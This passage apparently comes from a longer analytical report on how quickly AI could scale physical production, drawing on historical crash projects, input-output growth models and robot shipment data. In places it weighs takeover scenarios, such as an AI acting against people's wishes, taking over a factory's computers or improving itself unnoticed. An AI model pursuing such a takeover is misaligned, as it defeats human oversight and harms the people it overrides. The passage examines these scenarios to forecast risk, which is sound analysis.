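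A similar change has happened in software verification. Formally verifying a program means proving mathematically that it has some property, such as never crashing in a certain way. Experts needed 20 person-years to do this for seL4, the core of an operating system. On 22 October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs it had found (Anthropic, 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The two efforts aren't directly comparable, since some of the new proofs cover only single-threaded test programs and inputs up to a set size. Even so, formal verification has become practical for more than a hundred projects, when it used to be too expensive for almost any.

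These results are good evidence that k can be very large and that AI can be fast at more than routine work. They also apply to parts of a physical project, because a modern factory needs a lot of software and its designers do a lot of mathematics.

But in mathematics p is close to one, because almost none of the work is physical and a computer can check a proof. Mistakes can also be fixed quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, and the other results were unaffected. A comparable error in the design of a chemical plant might not show up until the plant was running, and fixing it could take months.

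The model also didn't have to succeed on most of its problems. It made progress on fewer than one in ten of the 4,000, which is an extraordinary result in mathematics because each solution is valuable by itself. A factory needs all of its essential parts to work, and its builders can't swap the hard problems for easier ones. They also have no equivalent of Lean for most physical questions. Even a protein designed by an AI has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it binds to its target. An AI could prove in an afternoon that a factory's control software will never crash, but engineers would still have to run the machines to find out how long the bearings last.

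## How fast have people completed very large projects?

Crash programmes show how far money and urgency can shorten physical work while people still do all the thinking. Their completion times are hard to compare because builders measure from different starting points and define "finished" differently.

| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship, average of 2,404 | Keel-laying | Delivery | 62 days |
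| Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* | Keel-laying, 8 November 1942 | Launch, 12 November 1942 | 4 days 15½ hours |
| Empire State Building | Start of construction, 17 March 1930 | Opening, 1 May 1931 | 410 days |
| Manhattan Project | US Army sets up the project, August 1942 | First test, 16 July 1945 | 35 months |
| Huoshenshan Hospital, Wuhan | Start of site work, 23 January 2020 | Handover, 2 February 2020 | 10 days |
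| Tesla's Shanghai factory | Ground-breaking, 7 January 2019 | Ready for production, October 2019 | about 10 months |
| xAI's Colossus data centre | Unclear, May or June 2024 | Online, early September 2024 | 122 days |

Only the *Robert E. Peary* and the Wuhan hospital took less than two weeks, and neither of those times includes making the parts.

### Learning to build one ship

Liberty ships were plain cargo vessels, about 134 metres long, that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. British shipbuilders brought plans to the United States in September 1940, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*, and the US Maritime Commission authorised more than 300 of the ships in June 1941. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) gives an average building time of 62 days for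 the 2,404 ships that 16 yards delivered by the end of October 1944.

The early ships took much longer. In the nine yards that delivered at least a hundred, the first ship took 237 days on average, and then the times fell as the yards repeated the design:

| Ships, in order of delivery | Average days from keel to delivery | Average hours of labour per ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 205 | 1,067,000 |
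| 41st to 50th | 59 | 663,000 |
| 91st to 100th | 51 | 540,000 |
| 191st to 200th (four yards) | 32 | 396,000 |
| 291st to 300th (four yards) | 36 | 384,000 |

Engineers often describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b), in which each doubling of the number built cuts the labour or time needed for the next one by the same percentage. Labour in these nine yards fell by about 15 per cent per doubling over the first hundred ships, which makes b about 0.24. Building time fits the curve less well, because it fell by about a third per doubling up to the fiftieth ship but only by about an eighth from the fiftieth to the hundredth.

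Over those hundred ships, building time fell by three quarters while the labour per ship fell by half. The drop in labour therefore explains only part of the speed-up, and the yards must also have done more of the work at once, or before they laid the keel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics credits a stripped-down design with standard parts, welding instead of riveting, and roomy sites where workshops could stand next to the slipways. Some yards had cranes that could lift 80 tons, where 20 was usual, so workers could build a whole deckhouse on land before laying the keel. Shipyard employment also grew from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.7 million at the end of 1943.

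Practice may explain less of the gain in productivity than the table suggests. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that accounting for the yards' investment in equipment changes estimates of learning, and that some of the gain came from lower quality.

Whatever the yards learned was partly specific to the ship. The Victory ship was the Liberty's faster successor, and one version was so similar that the Bureau calls it practically a sister ship. That version needed only about 11 per cent more labour than the average Liberty, but the first 16 took 105 days each. That is half as long as the first ten Liberties took in the big yards and twice as long as the tenth ten, so roughly one of the Liberty's two halvings in building time carried over to the new design. In manufacturing as a whole, productivity fell despite practice at making war goods. *The decline of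 US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* puts the fall in output from a given amount of labour and capital at 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944.

The *Robert E. Peary* came out of a competition between yards. Workers in Richmond, California, put together 250,000 parts in 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours*. That is about 37 parts a minute, which is believable only because the parts arrived in large prefabricated sections. The yard still had to fit the ship out after the launch, and it sailed on 22 November, two weeks after the keel-laying. (The French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship* gives 7 days, 14 hours and 29 minutes, probably because it counts to a later stage than the launch.)

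The Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942) reported that American yards delivered 68 Liberty ships that month, in an average of 56 days each. The *Peary* looks twelve times faster if its time is measured to the launch, but only four times faster if measured to the day it sailed.

In 1944 American shipyards delivered 720 Liberty ships, nearly two a day, by working on many at once. Each ship still took weeks to build. For a project that has to be finished in a week, that build time is more relevant than the number of ships delivered per day.

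### Work done before the clock started

Huoshenshan Hospital is the best example of a large building built in days. As Covid-19 overwhelmed Wuhan's hospitals, the authorities put thousands of workers on the site in round-the-clock shifts, and ten days later they had about 1,000 beds. But the hospital was a low structure made largely of prefabricated cabins, so most of the manufacturing had already happened in factories. The designers also had a model, a hospital that Beijing put up in about a week during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

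The 410 days for the Empire State Building leave out the demolition of the hotel on the site, which began in October 1929. With demolition, the project took 19 months. The builders saved time by overlapping the stages and repeating nearly the same floor many times. They started work before the architects had finished all the drawings. New York firms had also been building steel-framed towers for decades.

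Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 working days, though the figure is often quoted as simply 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) traces the number to China's state news agency, Xinhua, which counted from the permits to the connection of electricity. On a five-day week, that would be nearly eight months, but Bloomberg puts it at about six, so the crews presumably worked weekends.

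Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the factory was ready for production ten months after ground-breaking. At that point it was making only trial cars, and Tesla was still waiting for its final manufacturing licence. By the end of December the factory had made just under 1,000 cars fit for sale (Tesla, 2020) and had only just begun to produce battery packs on site.

Tesla had signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). The first deliveries came about 17 months later, when the plant was still smaller than the one Tesla had announced. Xinhua reported a planned capacity of 500,000 cars a year, but Tesla listed 150,000 as installed in October 2019. The factory was also for a car that Tesla already made in California, the Model 3.

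Tesla had unusual support in Shanghai. A Morningstar analyst told Bloomberg that the speed with which it got land, approvals and loans from state banks suggested strong backing from Beijing. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) puts the cost at $2 billion. Tesla later built a second plant in the same district. Even with that experience, it took nine months to get from the start of construction to the first product, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

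Colossus is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its AI models. It came online with 100,000 Nvidia chips over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, and Musk wrote that it had taken 122 days "from start to finish". That would put the start in early May, but Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reports that xAI selected the site only in June, so it isn't clear what Musk counted as the start.

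The project was still very fast. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that others had told the company to expect it to take 24 months, about six times as long as it did. Installing the computers was the quickest part. Training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment rolled onto the floor, according to NVIDIA (2024).

The site already had a vacant Electrolux factory on it. The city approved the project in what Hetzner calls extreme haste, and xAI took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* adds that xAI often planned to have power sooner than the grid could supply it.

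Chip manufacturing is probably the largest step left out of the 122 days. A commenter quoted in *Contra EY*, the reply to Yudkowsky that cites the Wright brothers, estimates that chips take about 14 to 24 weeks to make from raw materials. That is 98 to 168 days, about as long as the whole Memphis project. Buyers rarely notice the delay because plants make the same chips continuously, so some are usually nearly finished.

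xAI then doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days. This was a doubling time of three months, but only for a buyer. The first hundred thousand chips did nothing to manufacture the second, and the next doubling would have needed twice as many from the same suppliers.

### Old designs and new technology

Apart from the Manhattan Project, everything in the table was a version of something people already knew how to make. Sokolsky, who wrote *Contra EY*, thinks this is why lists of fast projects say so little about Yudkowsky's scenario. The essay takes its examples from a web page kept by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe:

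- The P-80 jet fighter took Lockheed 143 days to design and build.
- The *Spirit of St. Louis*, the aeroplane in which Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic, took 60 days.
- Apollo 8 flew to the Moon 134 days after someone first suggested it.
- The iPod took 290 days from the first designs to the shops.

Sokolsky objects that all of these projects relied on decades of earlier work. Lockheed's engineers in the 1940s could draw on about 30 years of experience with aeroplanes, whereas an AI trying to build molecular machinery would, like the Wright brothers, have little earlier work to draw on.

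The essay gives much longer times for new technologies. Sokolsky counts 63 years from the first working submarine to one that could sink a warship, and 40 years from Einstein's paper on relativity to the atomic bomb, with another nine before the first nuclear power station. According to the essay, LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for lighting, and digital photography took around 30 to overtake film. Based on these cases, Sokolsky predicts that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers.

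The direction of the argument is right, but the numbers depend heavily on the dates chosen. Nobody was trying to build a bomb in 1905. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first test came less than seven years later, 35 months after the Army set up its project. The 30 years given for digital photography end when it beat film on cost and quality, so that figure reflects the market more than the time it takes to invent a working camera.

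The Manhattan Project is therefore strong evidence against the 30-year estimate. It built new technology on an industrial scale in about three years. It moved that fast by spending about $2 billion, employing well over 100,000 people at its peak, pursuing several approaches at once because nobody knew which would work, and starting on full-scale plants before smaller ones had proved the processes. This is wasteful, and a government will pay for it only in an emergency. Even with that much money and many of the world's best physicists, the project still took years.

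Sokolsky also argues that an AI without a body has to work through people and existing machines until it has built replacements for both. The commenter on chips points out that no factory runs entirely without people, and that even a highly automated one makes only a specific set of products until someone physically changes the equipment. To make something other than cars, an AI that took over a car factory's computers would need new tooling, which would take time to get, and workers to install it.

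### Could a better builder beat these records?

Each record in the table shows that a job can be done in a certain time, but not that it can't be done faster. All of the records were set by human organisations, which are slowed by sleep, disagreements and misread drawings. Several commenters on *Contra EY* make similar arguments. One agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but doubts that this would take it as long as it takes people, at least if people cooperated. The commenter adds that a need for secrecy might slow the AI considerably.

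Another commenter points out that an AI would start with modern physics and materials science, which many earlier inventors had to wait for. It might also need only a few copies of a special device. Sokolsky notes that a common pencil depends on mines, ships, railways and tens of millions of workers, but the commenter replies that someone who wants only a handful of pencils doesn't need to recreate the whole industry.

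Ordinary projects give some support to the idea that a better builder could save a lot of time. The Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that only 8.5 per cent of more than 16,000 projects met both their budget and their deadline, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. In an earlier study of 245 large dams, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that construction took 8.6 years on average, 44 per cent longer than planned. Much of this delay comes from optimistic plans, late changes and disputes, and an AI that planned well and coordinated perfectly might avoid most of it.

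In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, the projects that overran least were built from many identical pieces. Solar farms went over budget by an average of 1 per cent and nuclear power stations by 120 per cent. The Liberty ships fit this pattern, but repetition is less useful for building something new in a hurry, because it helps only after the first few copies exist. A very good planner might work out much of what the shipyards learned, especially the order in which to do things, without building fifty ships first. It is less likely to foresee every way a new material or machine will go wrong.

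Colossus took a sixth of the time that xAI had been told to expect, and the best Liberty yards eventually built a ship in about a seventh of the time their first ones had needed. Doing the same jobs in a week would still require building 17 times faster than xAI did in Memphis and more than 40 times faster than Tesla did in Shanghai. Better coordination could save much of that time, but the chips alone took about three months or more to make.

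Past projects therefore suggest that people can build things they already know how to build much faster than they normally do, though a major plant usually still takes months. The hospital in Wuhan took less time because other people had already made the cabins, beds and medical equipment. An AI could also build quickly from existing stocks around the world, but it would need factories to replace them when they ran out.

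## How fast could automated factories multiply with today's technology?

An AI's output could keep multiplying only if its factories also built new factories. Today, a shortage of workers would soon slow this growth, because a firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone to run them gets little extra output.

Economists often approximate a whole economy with a formula such as

Y = K^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

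Here Y is output, N is the number of workers, and K is *capital*, meaning the buildings, machines and other durable equipment used in production. If K doubles and N stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, so doubling output takes eight times as much capital. But if machines can do all the work that people do, factories can increase N as well as K. Doubling both doubles output, and further doublings don't get harder.

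In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses official statistics to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. He assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence and no new production technology. He points out that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers would have good reason to reinvest far more.

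Some jobs may stay hard to automate for a long time. Binder argues that this would slow growth less than people expect, because workers replaced by machines could move into the remaining jobs. If one task in 20 still needs a person, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This is the same reasoning as in Amdahl's law, and it is rather generous because it assumes that any spare worker can do any remaining job. Still, a 20-fold increase in physical output would more than satisfy the moderate claim. An AI acting against people's wishes would have a harder time, because it couldn't rely on millions of them to retrain for the work its machines can't do.

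### Two rough estimates

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up even before robots can replace manual workers. In their first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AIs would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects.

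Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing average manual workers closer to the best would roughly double output, and running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it. People leaving office jobs that AI had taken over could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these three gains gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

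The estimate of a tenfold increase is probably too high. Top firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so the gains from better workers and better firms overlap. Extra labour also needs extra machines and materials, and a steel furnace that already runs day and night can't produce much more with extra workers. Even if the estimate is right, a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings, and it happens once. It could happen quickly because it needs few new machines, but a very large number of people would have to cooperate.

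In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the manual workers, which makes production self-replicating. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

The method they trust more compares the value factories add in a year with what the factories are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, that can in principle pay for a copy of the factory every year. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, but both figures should be in trillions. The US Department of Commerce's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) gives value added of $2.6845 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints official data, gives capital of $5.4642 trillion.

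The mistake doesn't affect the result, because only the ratio matters. A summary table in the note also prints the ratio upside down, but it is correct in the working. Manufacturing takes about two years to produce the value of its own capital. The capital stock would take that long to double only if none of the new equipment were used until all of it was ready. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows at a compound rate of about 49 per cent a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.49 years, or 17 months.

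Slow construction and the cost of robot labour would lengthen the doubling time. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Overall, they estimate that it would be roughly a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at the pace of a very good worker, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. However, that price depends on the manufacturer spreading the cost of a factory over many years, whereas an economy doubling in months would have to keep building new factories quickly. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and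 two years. They then lower it to about a year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

The note is rough by its own description, and its estimates are not entirely consistent. The appendix concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", while the main text says on the order of a year. Even a few years would be fast by past standards, since the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, by the note's count.

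Binder also arrives at about a year, but his estimate is not fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's. They thank him for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and both calculations rely on US government figures.

### From input-output tables to a growth rate

The ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, and it includes factories that make food and clothes. Binder avoids both problems with *input-output tables*, which list what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The American government surveys businesses every five years to compile its tables, and the latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in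 2017.

Calculating the growth rate requires three facts about each industry: the materials and services it uses up for each dollar of output, the buildings and machines it needs, and how quickly those wear out. For example, suppose an economy makes only machinery, producing 100 tonnes a year with a stock of 90 tonnes. Production uses up 40 tonnes as material, and another 6 tonnes replace worn-out machines. If the remaining 54 tonnes all join the stock, it grows at a rate of 54/90, or 60 per cent a year, and doubles in ln 2 / 0.6 years, about 14 months.

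With hundreds of industries the condition becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In this equation, x is the list of what every industry produces in a year, and g is the growth rate. A, D and B are tables of the materials, replacements and capital that each unit of output requires. The equation assumes that all output is reinvested and none goes to consumers. The value of g that solves it, with no industry's output below zero, is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

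Only one mix of industries can keep up that rate, and it contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the American economy does now. It includes little work by doctors, lawyers or babysitters, so the result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace them. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the American figures would give a growth rate of 0.61 a year, which means doubling about every 14 months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

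Since labour wouldn't be free, the model adds an industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres for the AI controlling them. A $30,000 robot working nearly around the clock would replace about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth about $260,000 a year, enough to cover its price in six weeks. One server, costing $425,000 including its share of the building and cooling, would replace about 130 workers.

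The computing figure depends on an estimate of how much processing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates vary by a factor of ten thousand. If each job needed a hundred times more processing than the model's estimate, a server would replace only 1.3 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would take nearly five years to earn back its cost, excluding electricity.

In the central estimates, robots and computing lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 14 months to 15. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not slow growth significantly. In the detailed results, however, such an increase raises the doubling time to just over two years, which is still very fast but much slower than 15 months.

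Longer working hours, however, would shorten the doubling time. The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much their plants could produce in a national emergency, and if every plant ran at that level, the doubling time would fall to about ten and a half months.

### Ores, energy and consumption

Growth at this pace would need a great deal of metal. Mining companies dig the richest deposits first, so the average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. In an economy five times as large, mining a tonne of copper might need twice as much equipment. But mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large increase in its costs slows the economy very little. Manufacturers can also use aluminium instead of copper in most wiring, and iron, the main ingredient of machinery, is plentiful.

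Oil is a tighter limit, because producing enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. If the economy ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead, Binder expects that it would take closer to two years than one to double, at today's costs.

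People would also want to consume some of what the machines produced. How much is a political and economic question that the input-output tables can't settle, so the model borrows a standard economic formula for how people trade consumption now against more of it later. The main results all include a delay before new capital comes into use, and all except the one for redesigned production methods also include a doubling of the equipment needed for mining:

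| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, plants at emergency level | 14 months |
| All output reinvested, plants running every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Part of output consumed, plants at emergency level | 2.2 years |
| Part of output consumed, plants running every hour of the week | 1.2 years |
| All output reinvested, production methods redesigned for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

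Real factories need some time for repairs and cooling, so an automated economy would probably fall between the emergency level and continuous running.

The estimate of 4 to 8 months is based on changing how factories work without inventing anything. An automated economy could do without the offices, car parks and driver's cabs that companies now build for their staff. It could also use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because when the economy doubles every year, a machine's output 20 years from now will be a negligible part of the total.

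If robots were cheap, some old production methods would become attractive again. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be quicker to copy than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. The growth rate that American production methods would allow with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because labour-saving inventions have increased the capital that factories need for the same output.

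This is the least certain result. It combines several uncertain adjustments. For the most optimistic version, the AI model Claude estimated how much designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, with no measurements to support its numbers.

### How lead times slow growth

Delays become more important as growth gets faster. Suppose capital produces r times its own value in new capital each year, and each addition takes a time L to come into use. The equipment that starts work today then came from the smaller economy that existed L years ago. If the economy grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller at that point by a factor of exp(−g·L), so

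g = r · exp(−g·L)

With no lead time, g equals r. If r is 2, meaning that capital produces twice its own value each year, the economy doubles in ln 2 / 2 years, or about 4 months. If the lead time L is instead half a year, the equation becomes g = 2 × exp(−g/2). Solving it by trial gives g ≈ 1.134, so the economy doubles in ln 2 / 1.134 years, or just over 7 months.

The same equation gives the doubling time for machines that are much more productive than any in the model:

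| Capital produced per year, as a multiple of existing capital (r) | No lead time | Lead time of one month | Lead time of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 days | 146 days | 223 days |
| 20 | 13 days | 27 days | 73 days |
| 200 | 1.3 days | 10 days | 37 days |

Making machines a hundred times more productive would make them double a hundred times faster if there were no lead time, but only six times faster with a lead time of six months. To double every week despite that delay, they would have to produce more than two billion times their own value each year. Doubling times of days therefore require shorter lead times as well as higher productivity.

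Binder's main results assume an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders add materials gradually, so in a factory that takes a year to build, the average beam is in place for about six months before the factory opens. These delays are realistic for a builder as good as the best today. Tesla's Shanghai factory, for example, took ten months from ground-breaking to being ready for production. The more optimistic versions of the model assume that robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months.

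Lead times look most troublesome in chip-making. An advanced chip spends about three months in production, and a new chip plant takes a long time to build and even longer to reach full output. But long lead times don't have to stop growth if people start early enough. If the economy doubled every year, a plant that took three years to build would open in an economy eight times larger, so builders would have to start on eight times the capacity needed at the time. This would be expensive, but chip-making is a small enough share of all capital that the economy could probably afford it.

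A better reason to worry about chips is that the tables average over each industry, so one row can combine simple chips, the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. If growth depended on one specialised machine that only a few firms knew how to build, the model would not show that bottleneck. A shortage of such machines might not slow the first doubling much, since people could use older types of chip for many purposes, but it could delay later doublings.

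### Starting from today's economy

An economy can double in a year only if it already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has many shops and offices but few machine tools and hardly any robots that can work without supervision. Binder models the shift to that mix with a simpler table of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest in each industry, while people keep consuming as much as they do now.

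Machinery and metal production can double within months because they are a small part of the present American economy. Power generation is the slowest important industry to double, since it is already large and needs a lot of capital. Every other industry uses energy, so energy output is a fair measure of the size of the whole economy. The first doubling of energy output takes about four to five years on the most plausible assumptions, and the second about two more. The first doubling takes 2.4 years even with no construction delays and every plant operating at emergency level.

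In the model, converting existing buildings and equipment would save an AI a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of them, but much of that is housing, which is no use for making machines, and people are already using most of the rest to produce things they need.

The planner has some unrealistic advantages. Automation works fully from the first day, and no investor hesitates or backs the wrong industry. On the other hand, technology never improves in the model, and companies would probably have automated a good deal before AI could do every job.

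New technologies also take time to spread. Binder replies that nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference. That is a fair point about forecasting the date, but it doesn't support the strong claim, because a few years would matter a great deal to people who want to know how much warning they would get after such an AI exists. Binder also expects governments to slow the spread of robots but not stop it, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than the others.

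### Why do economists forecast so much less?

In a widely cited analysis, the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 1 per cent to the American economy over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities. Someone who thinks full automation is more than ten years away could accept both results, because Acemoglu estimates what AI will do in the next few years and Binder calculates what would follow if it could do everything.

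Acemoglu's and Binder's figures also measure different things. Acemoglu's is for gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods and services at market prices. When machines make goods very cheap, those goods count for less in GDP, and services that people still want from other people, such as childcare or live singing, count for more. Measured GDP could therefore grow much more slowly than the number of factories. For this reason Binder counts physical output, which is a better measure of how fast an AI could build things.

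Davidson had already worked through many of the objections in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Critics argue, for example, that growth of 30 per cent a year is far outside the historical record, that no part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth, and that limits to automation will probably prevent it. Davidson found some of these partly convincing, but still thought that advanced AI could plausibly cause explosive growth. Binder's numbers are more extreme. Growth of 30 per cent a year doubles output in 2.6 years, whereas a doubling time of 14 months means growth of about 80 per cent a year.

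The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* criticises Davidson's work and a similar analysis by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Its author agrees that AI will speed up science and technology, but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower. The paper targets endogenous growth theory, in which a richer economy does more research and that research makes it richer. Binder's calculation doesn't rely on this loop because it assumes no research.

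The estimate relies on full automation, and the input-output tables can't show whether or when that will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is right, and it applies to Davidson and Hadshar's estimates too.

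If full automation happens, these models support doubling times of months to years with known technology. This strongly supports the moderate claim, but the models don't support doubling times of days. Even at one doubling every four months, growing from a thousand robots to a billion would take nearly seven years. Existing factories could shorten that by building the first few million robots, but they would need time to re-equip, and each later doubling would still take months.

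### Robots in 2026

The models assume robots that can do any manual job, which nobody has built yet. Binder argues that the hardware is nearly good enough but that robots lack competent control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and people with a simple two-fingered hook for an artificial hand can farm and weld. AI is starting to provide that control, and robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

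These examples are more convincing about what simple machinery can do than about how fast it can do it. The model depends on each robot working at a human pace around the clock. If robots worked at a quarter of that pace, the economy would need four times as many, which is much the same as each robot costing four times as much. That is within the tenfold cost increase that Binder considered, so the economy could still double in about two years. Slow robots would therefore be enough for the moderate claim, but only if they could do every essential job.

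Most robots in factories today are far less flexible than this. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles in about eight years. The federation puts the world average at 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 65.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, although counts vary widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, 432 per cent more than a year earlier. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three other counts for the same period: 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, and over 30,000 from a Chinese alliance for Chinese companies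 alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a figure of more than 40,000 from the head of another Chinese industry body.

An increase of 432 per cent in a year means shipments doubled every five months. This is faster than almost anything in Binder's model, but it is a different kind of growth, since the robots contribute very little to making the next batch. People make them in ordinary factories with parts from ordinary suppliers. Production can grow this quickly because it is still tiny compared with the industries it draws on. A robot body needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car, and 50,000 robots a year use little of the world's supply of motors and batteries.

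If shipments kept doubling every five or six months, they would grow from about 50,000 a year to 10 million in three to four years. Binder's model also reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years, so the number of robots may not be the main obstacle. It is much less certain that they could do the work. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that industry is using more of them, but Chinese manufacturers are still using them on trial production lines. It would be a better sign that self-replicating production was close if robots did a large share of the work in robot factories and in the mines and plants that supply them.

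## Could physical production ever double in days?

Estimates of doubling times of months to years assume that machines stay as they are now. Binder expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would be inventing better ways to make things. Some writers think production could eventually double in weeks or even days. They base this on economic history, living things that copy themselves, and the fall in costs as manufacturers gain experience.

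### Economic history

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky that year, divides the human past into eras of steady growth:

| Era | What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Population | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | Population and output | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
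| Industry | World output | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Hanson writes that if machines with human-level intelligence brought another speed-up of this size, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures imply a slower range of about three weeks to three months, since 15 years divided by 250 is 22 days, and divided by 60 is 91 days. Doubling every week would require a 780-fold speed-up, about three times the larger of the two in the table.

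Two transitions are also very little to base a forecast on. The second speed-up was only about a quarter the size of the first. If the next one shrank in the same proportion, growth would become about 14 times faster and the economy would double roughly once a year, which is close to Binder's result from input-output tables. The historical record gives no reason to prefer one of these extrapolations over the other.

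Hanson acknowledges that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but says it would also be foolish to ignore them. The history does weaken the common objection that rapid growth lies far outside anything in the record, because the growth of the past two centuries would have looked just as impossible to a farmer in 1500.

Hanson also explains how growth could speed up. He expects the first human-level machines to be computer simulations of scanned human brains. Firms could make these workers much faster than people can raise and train children, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't give a particular doubling time, because Hanson never works out how quickly mines and smelters could be used to build more of themselves.

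He also forecasts a warning period. He calculates that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would start doubling annually within three years of a noticeable departure from the usual trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. He thinks it unlikely any time soon that a single machine will improve itself unnoticed within a week and then take over the world, as some people imagine, though he calls such scenarios interesting.

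### Living things

Bacteria can double in hours, but they are very simple, so in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days at 29°C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair would become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats, a more cautious comparison, can double in about six weeks. A commenter on the note adds duckweed, a small floating plant that can double in a day or two, and argues that there is no hard physical reason why a solar panel should need a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

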